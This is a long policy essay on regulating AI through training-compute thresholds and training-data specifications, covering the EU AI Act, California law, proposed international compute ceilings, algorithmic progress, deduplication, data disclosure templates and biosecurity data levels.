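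Two operations may not be equivalent, because they can differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each number. AI chips commonly use 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles how many operations a chip can perform in a second. The annex counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The 16 H100s that perform 3.8 × 10²¹ operations in a week at 16 bits would therefore perform about 7.7 × 10²¹ at 8 bits with the same utilisation.

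Counting operations equally at every precision is sensible for predicting what a model can do. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. Equal counting is less suitable for a rule that limits hardware, because switching to lower precision raises the count without adding chips.

Very low precision makes the definition even harder to apply. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each parameter in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. The JRC study suggests that the 6 in the architecture formula could fall to 0.16 for such a model. It bases this figure on the energy that the two kinds of arithmetic use, which is questionable because an addition is still one operation however little energy it takes. If the additions use whole numbers, they may not be floating-point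 operations, which are what the Act counts.

The count also depends on how the software multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. The ordinary method for two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications and nearly as many additions. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven multiplications of half-size matrices instead of eight, but requires some extra additions. Using it once removes an eighth of the multiplications and gives the same product, apart from small rounding errors.

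In theory, far greater savings are possible. Decades of work had brought the exponent of *n* down from 3 to about 2.37. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. When *n* is 10,000, *n*³ is 10¹², *n* to the power 2.37 is about 3 × 10⁹, and *n* to the power 9/4 is 10⁹. But the exponent describes only how the work grows with *n*, and constant factors can make a theoretically faster method slower at every size anyone uses. No developer is known to train frontier models with methods that approach these exponents. Even Strassen's method is rare in AI training, because it needs extra memory, loses some accuracy, and doesn't suit chips whose circuits are designed for ordinary multiplication.

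If a developer adopted a faster method, the count of operations the chips performed would fall, while 6 × *P* × *D* would stay the same, because neither the parameters nor the tokens would have changed. A standard would have to specify whether it meant the operations performed or the operations that the ordinary method would have needed. The second definition would be more stable, and it has a precedent in the cetane number, which is also defined by one agreed procedure. That works for fuel laboratories because EN 590 names the test engine, whereas the annex lets each provider choose its own counting method.

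## Limits on training compute and why their meaning changes

Training compute matters in law only when it is compared with a threshold, which can be a trigger or a ceiling. A developer who crosses a trigger takes on duties but may continue training, while a developer subject to a ceiling must stay below it. The compute thresholds now in force in Europe and the United States are triggers. A ceiling is closer to a limit in EN 590, because it permits computation up to a set amount and forbids any more, but so far ceilings exist only in proposals for international agreements.

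### Triggers in European and American law

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. By contrast, a batch of diesel well over the sulphur limit fails even if the seller can show that it would do no harm. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the same duties. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it may consider the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to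 such models.

The United States had a compute threshold before the EU did. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also required cloud companies to report very large clusters of chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody established how accurate the reports would be if a developer had something to hide.

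State law has partly replaced it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶. It counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Developers above the threshold must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

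California's revenue test fits poorly with the advice that the state's governor had commissioned. In it, Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small firms can build influential models, and they gave DeepSeek as an example.

### Four proposed ceilings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals from 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets the lowest threshold, followed by *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues). *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) set the two highest.

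| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Fastest cluster allowed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | no limit, but monitoring above 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ |

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect AI that far exceeds human abilities to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute as a proxy. They also do not know how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Since they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that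 is too low, they chose a figure slightly below the compute used to train strong models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The gap between 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ is partly a buffer against better algorithms, but it is small. Scher and his co-authors use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the buffer would last only one year.

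Supporters of limits on training compute cite arms control as a precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits that forced navies to scrap existing ships, and a 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These treaties show that governments can agree on numerical caps. But a 150-kiloton explosion releases the same energy whatever the bomb's design, whereas a training run of 10²⁴ operations can produce a much better model in one year than in another.

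Under the draft agreement, any unauthorised run above these limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft does not include a right to contest that presumption like the one EU providers have. However, the agreement's technical body could authorise exceptions in advance for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute for a different reason. They argue that tests of dangerous abilities can find only the dangers testers know to look for, while compute is objective and can be limited before a model exists. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but found them too complex to make a clear threshold. The status of their 10²⁵ figure is less clear than the table suggests. They introduce it as "an initial ceiling" often cited in regulatory proposals, but also say that crossing such figures triggers closer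 scrutiny, which would make it a trigger rather than a ceiling. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, and the later one lists 10²⁵ as a prohibition.

The ceilings of 10²⁷ FLOP are stricter than they look, because both proposals also require a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP and limit the speed of clusters. Miotti and colleagues would allow at most 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so a run would take 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to reach the ceiling. Aguirre's limit is ten times as high, so the same run would take about 116 days. The speed limit therefore determines how long other governments would have to notice and respond if someone tried to exceed the ceiling.

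Scher and colleagues use speed in a similar way for small clusters. They would leave groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at full speed, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

### What 10²⁵ operations buy after three years

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute by changing the model's architecture, the training algorithm, or the choice of training text. Researchers estimate the pace by comparing how much compute earlier and later models need to reach the same performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues.

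More recent estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which draws on work from 2024 to 2026. Regulators could not enforce a sulphur limit if laboratories' measurements differed this much, and algorithmic progress has no reference test to resolve the disagreement.

The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* operations after *t* years achieves what would have taken *C* × *gᵗ* at the start. To hold the permitted level of ability constant, a regulator would have to lower the limit to *C* ÷ *gᵗ*. With threefold progress, *g* is 3, and after three years

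10²⁵ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁶

If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of three each year, a developer who stayed at a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP could build, three years later, a model that would originally have needed 27 times as much compute. To preserve the ceiling's original meaning, the regulator would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

A limit that starts at the right level becomes too loose by a factor of two after ln 2 ÷ ln *g* years. For *g* = 3, this is 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The table gives the result for other rates, including a tenfold rate that is only an illustration between the published extremes.

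| Efficiency gain per year | After three years, 10²⁵ buys what once took | Limit needed to hold ability constant | Time until the limit is too loose by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 3.6 months |
| 60-fold | 2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 months |

A regulator could lengthen the interval by making the first limit too strict. If the limit started at half the intended level, it would take about 15 months at the threefold rate to reach double that level, and it would stay within a factor of two of the intended level throughout. For the first half of that period, however, it would forbid runs that the regulator considers acceptable.

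The limit in the last row would be absurdly low, because a single A100 at top speed performs 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in about two days. Even if progress does not continue at that rate for three years, the right limit depends heavily on the rate, which researchers have measured only roughly.

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues equate this with about two years of ordinary progress. A committee that met every seven months to review its compute limit would have found at one meeting that the limit had become about seven times too loose.

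Even so, a fixed ceiling would slow development. Between 2018 and 2024, developers increased the compute of notable models at least fourfold a year. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the combined effect was like multiplying compute by 12 every year. Once developers reached the ceiling, only the efficiency gains would continue. Growth would be much slower, but a government that wanted to prevent a particular ability would only delay it.

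### Data, distillation and reuse

Better data, like better algorithms, can improve a model without changing its training compute. A token from a good textbook adds as much to that total as one from an advertisement, so the total stays the same when a developer replaces poor text with better text.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute spent on another model. In the example used earlier to explain the EU's counting rules, the small model's official total was 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, although training its teacher had taken 3.6 × 10²⁵. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly addresses this, because the final training run in that example took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, which is above their monitoring threshold. The developer would have to disclose the training data and use only approved techniques, and their definition of techniques includes ways of generating data.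 The authorities could therefore refuse permission for distillation, but they would have to examine the data and the method, because they could not detect distillation from the number of operations.

Developers can also start from an existing model. Many models trained with large amounts of compute are already public, so a ceiling on new runs does not remove them. Scher and his co-authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They would therefore forbid more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on any model that predates the agreement. This still allows a good deal. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1, the limit is enough for about 41 billion tokens:

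10²³ ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁰

SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was much more lenient than the draft treaty. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it treated a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 300 times the treaty's figure. Heim and Koessler cite large gains from work after pretraining, and these favour the treaty's stricter approach.

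### Compute spent when a model is used

Running a finished model is called inference. A developer or user can often get better results by using more compute for inference, for instance by letting the model reason longer or try a problem many times. Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 5 percent of its attempts and the user can quickly check each answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Making 60 attempts therefore raises the chance of success from 5 percent to about 95 percent without any further training.

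*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does much more computation for each answer. If these figures are roughly right for some abilities, the second model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds. Ansari also found that the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory approach did not cover inference.

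Inference is an imperfect substitute for training. Repeated attempts help most when someone can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for a computer program that either runs or crashes and hard for a political strategy. Each new problem also requires more inference compute, whereas the developer trains the model once. Barnett adds that if a dangerous task needed a lot of inference, it might be possible only on large clusters that a treaty would already monitor. That would help with a ceiling backed by inspections, but not with the EU's trigger, which applies only to training.

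### Whether to raise or lower the EU threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Ansari notes in his paper on hardware that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

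The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the 10²⁵ threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months, but the Commission had not committed to changing it. A paper by Ansari dated September 2026 still gave 10²⁵ as the figure in force. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing it.

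Advice conflicts on whether to raise or lower the threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, pointed out that the Commission could raise it to cover fewer models, or lower it because DeepSeek had built a strong model with relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically.

Raising the threshold and lowering it both make sense, because they serve different purposes. If the EU wants to supervise the few most advanced models, it has to raise the threshold as developers use more compute. If it wants to supervise every model with a certain level of ability, it has to lower the threshold as methods improve. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, the first policy would raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ in three years, and the second would lower it to 3.7 × 10²³. The two figures differ by a factor of more than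 1,700.

The Act's text does not make clear whether the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of ability or to cover only the leaders. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the number under the first aim. It also mentions more efficient hardware, which makes large runs cheaper and more common, and is a reason to raise the number under the second. If the threshold stays at 10²⁵, it will cover more models every year, while increasingly capable models can stay below it.

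A standards committee would have trouble revising a compute limit often enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. The first of these standards to give companies a presumption of conformity covers quality management and appeared in October 2026. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and instead points companies to a code of practice that does not give them that presumption. CEN has managed the diesel standard well with revisions every few years, but at the threefold yearly rate, a compute limit would become nine times too loose in two years.

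### A first filter or an unstable proxy

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that such thresholds are shortsighted. Ansari summarizes her as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk keeps changing, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore what people can do to improve a model when they run it.

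Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude proxy. For their purpose, it is enough that models above the threshold are more likely to need testing than models below it, and that testing a harmless model costs little compared with training it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that the largest runs are also worth watching because the developers who spend most will often be the first to reach a new ability. If their models are examined early, others can prepare defences before cheaper models catch up.

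Hooker's objection is strongest for the models that a compute threshold misses. A large, harmless model only undergoes some unnecessary tests, but a small, dangerous one may never be tested. If the threshold stays fixed, the number of small, dangerous models below it grows as methods improve. The EU can partly remedy this by designating individual models, but the Commission has to know about a model first.

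Bommasani and colleagues give further reasons why compute thresholds "should not be used alone". Models for different kinds of material, such as text and images, use vastly different amounts of compute, so no single number suits all of them. Compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. The researchers still rate it as perhaps the best cost-based measure, because dataset size and training spending are harder to compare across companies. They generally advise matching the threshold to the purpose of the rule. A government worried about misuse could rely on tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and one worried about widespread disruption could count users.

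Compute works reasonably well as a trigger. Developers know the figure early, a false alarm does only modest harm, and regulators can add other criteria to catch what compute misses. A compute ceiling has no second stage at which to correct mistakes. It prevents a harmless run above the limit and allows a dangerous one below it, so the instability that Hooker describes affects the outcome directly. Those who drafted the treaty proposals know this and accept the loss of harmless runs because they think the alternative could be extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely has little reason to accept the same ceiling.

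### Lowering a ceiling on a schedule

If methods improve steadily, a government could lower the ceiling steadily as well. The simplest way would be to agree a timetable in advance, much as the EU announced its lower sulphur limits years before they took effect. But the government would have to assume a rate of progress. If it assumed threefold a year and the true rate were tenfold, the ceiling would be 37 times too loose after three years. The reverse error would make it 37 times too strict.

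Al Ramiah and colleagues would measure progress instead of predicting it. An expert panel would choose a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. This is a sensible use of tests that the authors consider too incomplete to serve as the limit itself. But the panel would learn about a better method only after someone had used it, and only if the developer disclosed the model and its compute. A developer that kept an efficient method secret would keep its advantage over competitors and also avoid the lower threshold that disclosure would trigger.

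Scher and colleagues propose collecting this information from training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which developers would have to report in advance. Under their proposal, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This is much quicker than an EU delegated act, but either government could undo a tighter limit by withholding its consent.

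Revising the limit quickly still leaves the problem of how low it must go. At the threefold rate, a ceiling that started at 10²⁴ would have to fall to 10²² after a little over four years. A small company with 16 H100s could reach that in a week at full speed. A rule that at first restricted a few dozen wealthy developers would then restrict thousands of ordinary businesses and university departments. It would also be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing methods can mostly detect sites with 10,000 H100s but struggle with much smaller ones. After three years of threefold progress, about 370 chips could do the work of 10,000.

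Refiners had to make cleaner diesel to meet the sulphur limit of 10 mg/kg, but once they had done so, they could sell as much as they liked under the same limit. A falling compute ceiling, by contrast, would have no final value unless training methods stopped improving.

### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues accept this conclusion and propose stopping the progress. Their agreement would prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the limits harder to verify. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but give three reasons why they think it is necessary here. Steady improvement would eventually make home computers dangerous, and monitoring them would be difficult and objectionable. A sudden improvement like the transformer could undermine the limits. And a method quite different from today's might need so little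 compute that no ceiling would affect it.

Barnett, who also helped write the agreement, thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Both papers suggest that the small number of researchers would make this somewhat easier. Scher and his co-authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that states may not let foreign inspectors examine classified programmes.

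The restrictions would regulate the training process as well as its inputs. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. Without these controls, the meaning of a limit on inputs would change as training methods improved. EN 590 leaves refiners free to improve their methods, since a better refinery does not make a milligram of sulphur more harmful to a catalyst.

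The proposal is stronger than a ceiling alone because it addresses the main reason a ceiling becomes less effective over time. Its weakness is that AI systems may now be doing some of the research. Scher and his co-authors would let everyone keep running existing models, provided that none was dangerous or could do much to automate AI research. That condition was easier to meet in 2025 than it is at the end of 2026. An AI system produced OpenAI's recent proof about matrix multiplication, the main computation in a training run. Barnett expects that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate the work, and that governments would then have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how developers train new ones. Monitoring use would mean tracking much smaller groups of chips, since a model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train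 can run on a few.

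## Writing a specification for training data

A limit on training compute does not restrict what the training data contains. A data specification would need to cover a dataset's contents and origin as well as its size. Plausible entries are size, source and licence, collection dates, duplication, machine-generated text, personal data and hazardous content.

### Size, dates and duplicates

A computer can count tokens exactly, but the total depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokenizer may keep "unbelievably" whole while another splits it into three, and for some languages the totals can differ several-fold. A standard could name one tokenizer, as EN 590 names one test engine, so that two laboratories would get the same total from the same files. More data generally makes a model more capable, but the total is a weak guide to harm because 10 trillion tokens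 of shopping pages give the same total as 10 trillion tokens of scientific papers.

Collection dates are also easy to record, because the software that downloads web pages can log the time of each download. But a page downloaded in 2026 may date from 1998, and the text alone often doesn't reveal when someone wrote it. Dates show how outdated a model's information may be. A developer who doesn't need recent data can also use them to screen out machine-written text, which was rare on the web before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

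Duplication comes closest to a laboratory measurement. Exact copies are easy to find, because software can compute a short code from each document and look for matching codes. For near copies, such as two newspapers' versions of the same agency report, it can cut each document into overlapping runs of five words and compare them:

similarity = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in either

If two reports contain 500 different runs between them and share 400, their similarity is 0.8. A collection of 10 billion documents has about 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, far too many to compare in this way. A common method, MinHash, reduces each document to a fingerprint of, say, 128 numbers, which software can use to find likely matches quickly. Each number matches between two documents with a probability equal to their similarity, so the share of matching numbers is an estimate of it. For a true similarity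 of 0.8, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 128) ≈ 0.035

Duplication matters because a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data, and doing so can infringe copyright or expose private details. If two laboratories made their fingerprints independently, the reproducibility, *R*, would be about 2.77 × 0.035, or roughly 0.1. If the standard also fixed the random numbers used to make the fingerprints, both laboratories would get the same answer and *R* would be zero.

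### Properties that need records or judgement

Nobody can establish a text's source by analysing it. The same paragraph may appear on a thousand websites, with the author's permission on only one. The developer therefore has to record the source and licence at collection, and outsiders have to trust or audit those records, as they do with organic food. The records bear mainly on copyright, and a model trained on fully licensed virology journals could still learn something dangerous.

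Developers know about the synthetic data they generate themselves, but machine-written text on the web rarely has a label, so anyone who wants to know its share must estimate it with a detector. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of machine-written documents and, wrongly, 5 percent of human-written ones. If a tenth of the dataset is machine-written, the detector flags 13.5 percent of it. A laboratory that knows both rates can correct the result:

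true share = (flagged share − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05)

This gives the correct figure of 10 percent. But the detector's rates change when new models appear. If it catches only 60 percent of their text, it flags 10.5 percent of the dataset, and the same correction gives 6.5 percent, with no sign that the estimate is wrong. Synthetic data is also only weakly linked to harm, because although it can pass on another model's abilities or errors, much of it is harmless practice material.

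Software can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format with few mistakes. References to people are harder to find, since "Jordan" may be a person, a country or a brand, and "the mayor's eldest daughter" identifies someone without naming her. The harm to privacy also depends on context. A patient's name in a leaked medical file would usually do more harm than a minister's name in a news report.

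Hazardous content is the property most directly linked to the dangers that supporters of a compute ceiling worry about, and it is the hardest to measure. It is usually detected with a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. If a dataset of 10 billion documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, a classifier that catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will flag 99,000 hazardous documents and about 100 million harmless ones. That is 1.001 percent of the dataset, although only 0.001 percent is hazardous, and the classifier would flag 1.000 percent of a dataset with no hazardous documents. A developer willing to lose 100 million harmless documents can still use such a classifier to remove content, but a regulator could hardly use it to measure how much hazardous content a dataset contains.

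### Disclosure in Europe and California

The EU and California both require developers to publicly describe their training data. The EU rule covers every provider of a general-purpose model, including free and open-source ones. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form they must complete. The AI Office can now fine providers who break the rule up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

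California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The table compares the EU template with the law's amended text, taken from *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

| Property | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Size | one of three ranges for each type of content | number of data points, which may be a range |
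| Source and licence | large public datasets, most-scraped web domains, whether the provider licensed any data | sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether any of it is under copyright, trademark or patent |
| Dates | month of the latest collection | period of collection, dates of first use |
| Duplication | nothing specific | whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data |
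| Machine-generated text | whether the provider had any made for training, and which models produced it | whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Personal data | whether the provider used data from users of its services | whether the data include personal information |
| Hazardous content | measures for removing illegal content | nothing specific |

Neither the template nor the Californian law limits any of these properties, so a developer can comply by describing its data truthfully, whatever the data contain.

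The EU template sets numerical thresholds for how much detail a provider must give. The size ranges for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A provider must name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public datasets of that type used in training. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it could leave a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens unnamed, though it would still have to describe such datasets in general terms. For pages it scraped itself, the provider lists the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content.

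These thresholds can help a newspaper find out whether a developer used its archive. They are less useful for finding hazards, because a file of measurements on a dangerous virus could be tiny by comparison. The entry on illegal content doesn't solve this problem either, because it is meant for material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist content, and most information about pathogens is legal.

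The European Commission kept the training-data summary general partly to protect trade secrets. Providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and the AI Office will not check individual works.

Published disclosures in California are also broad. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls California's disclosure law "modest on its face". Even so, xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has challenged it in court, arguing that the state is compelling it to speak and that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals.

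In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement of California's training-transparency law against xAI while the case continues. The judge found that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the free-speech organisation's brief on appeal, which supported a relaxed constitutional test for such laws. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the duty remains in force.

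A specification would require far more detail than either disclosure rule does. Developers would probably have a weaker trade-secret objection if they gave test results to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them, but the xAI case suggests that American companies would still contest a demanding specification.

### Standards for data quality

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC 5259. Nemko Digital, a certification company, lists five parts, covering terminology, measures, management, process and governance. Part 2, on measures, seems most like EN 590. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), has 23 quality characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance, representativeness and identifiability. The European edition is ISO/IEC's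 *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

An organisation that uses Part 2 chooses which characteristics and measures apply to its data and sets its own acceptance criteria, which can be qualitative. Two companies could therefore follow the standard correctly while one accepted a dataset that the other rejected. ISO/IEC (2024) describes Part 3 as requirements for a quality management process and states that it "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". The series is mostly a rule on management, in the terms used earlier.

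The series works best for data with a defined purpose. If a bank has 1,000 customer records and 30 lack an age, the records are 97 percent complete for age. The bank can also check representativeness by comparing its records with the customers it wants to make predictions about, whom ISO/IEC calls the target population. A frontier model has no single target population, and nobody can list everything a complete collection of human writing would contain. None of the 23 characteristics is specifically about dangerous knowledge.

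JTC 21, the European AI standards committee, has been drafting its own standard on datasets, prEN 18284, since September 2024. According to the project summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the standard will provide metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, but the summary does not mention limits. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish their delayed AI Act standards by the last quarter of 2026. Portail Qualité still listed prEN 18284 as under development in July 2026, and CEN does not appear to have published it since.

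Publication would not give the standard legal force straight away. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews each standard against the AI Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it are then presumed to comply with the law.

### Biosecurity data levels

The closest match to a graded specification for data is in biology. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting newly created biological data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs), based on the abilities the data could give an AI model. The table gives simplified definitions and some of the controls for each level.

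| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | all data not listed below | none, apart from optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | managed access, logs of use, limits on download speed |
| BDL-2 | data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | proof of identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
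| BDL-3 | data on what makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | approval of each use, secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural strains | screening before access, secure research environment, facial recognition |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their software to the data and can take away only results that have passed a check. If the environment held the most hazardous data, they could not export the parameters of a model trained there.

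Under the proposal, the scientist in charge of an experiment would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying types of experiment, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. Classifying data before collection has an advantage because the laboratory knows which virus it is studying and what it is measuring, whereas someone searching a finished training set would have to find the same results among trillions of tokens. The proposal does not cover existing data, so it could slow the growth of the problem but would not remove dangerous material already in circulation.

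The levels rest on the assumption that data mainly give a model abilities closely related to their content. Bloomfield and colleagues cite early experiments in which models trained without certain virus data did worse on virus tasks. But they note that several models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will replicate, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If that approach works well enough, the levels would need revising.

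The wording is not yet precise enough for a standard. Each definition above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things, a phrase Bloomfield and colleagues themselves cite as an example of vagueness in existing research rules. They want the board to replace the phrase with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

The idea has considerable support among scientists. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) reports that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent misuse. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) says they endorsed the framework itself. The Berke version says only that they endorsed data controls, which the levels are meant to help design.

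Supporters of open science worry that controls would delay useful work. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an admirer of the proposal, considers how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. In January 2020, vaccine designers started work within days of the release of the virus's genome. Genetic sequences of such a virus would normally fall under BDL-1, and measurements of how it infects people under BDL-3.

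Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. That answers much of the objection, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first, and in early January 2020 Covid-19 looked like a cluster of pneumonia cases in one city. The exemption also might not cover related viruses, whose data can be just as useful to vaccine designers.

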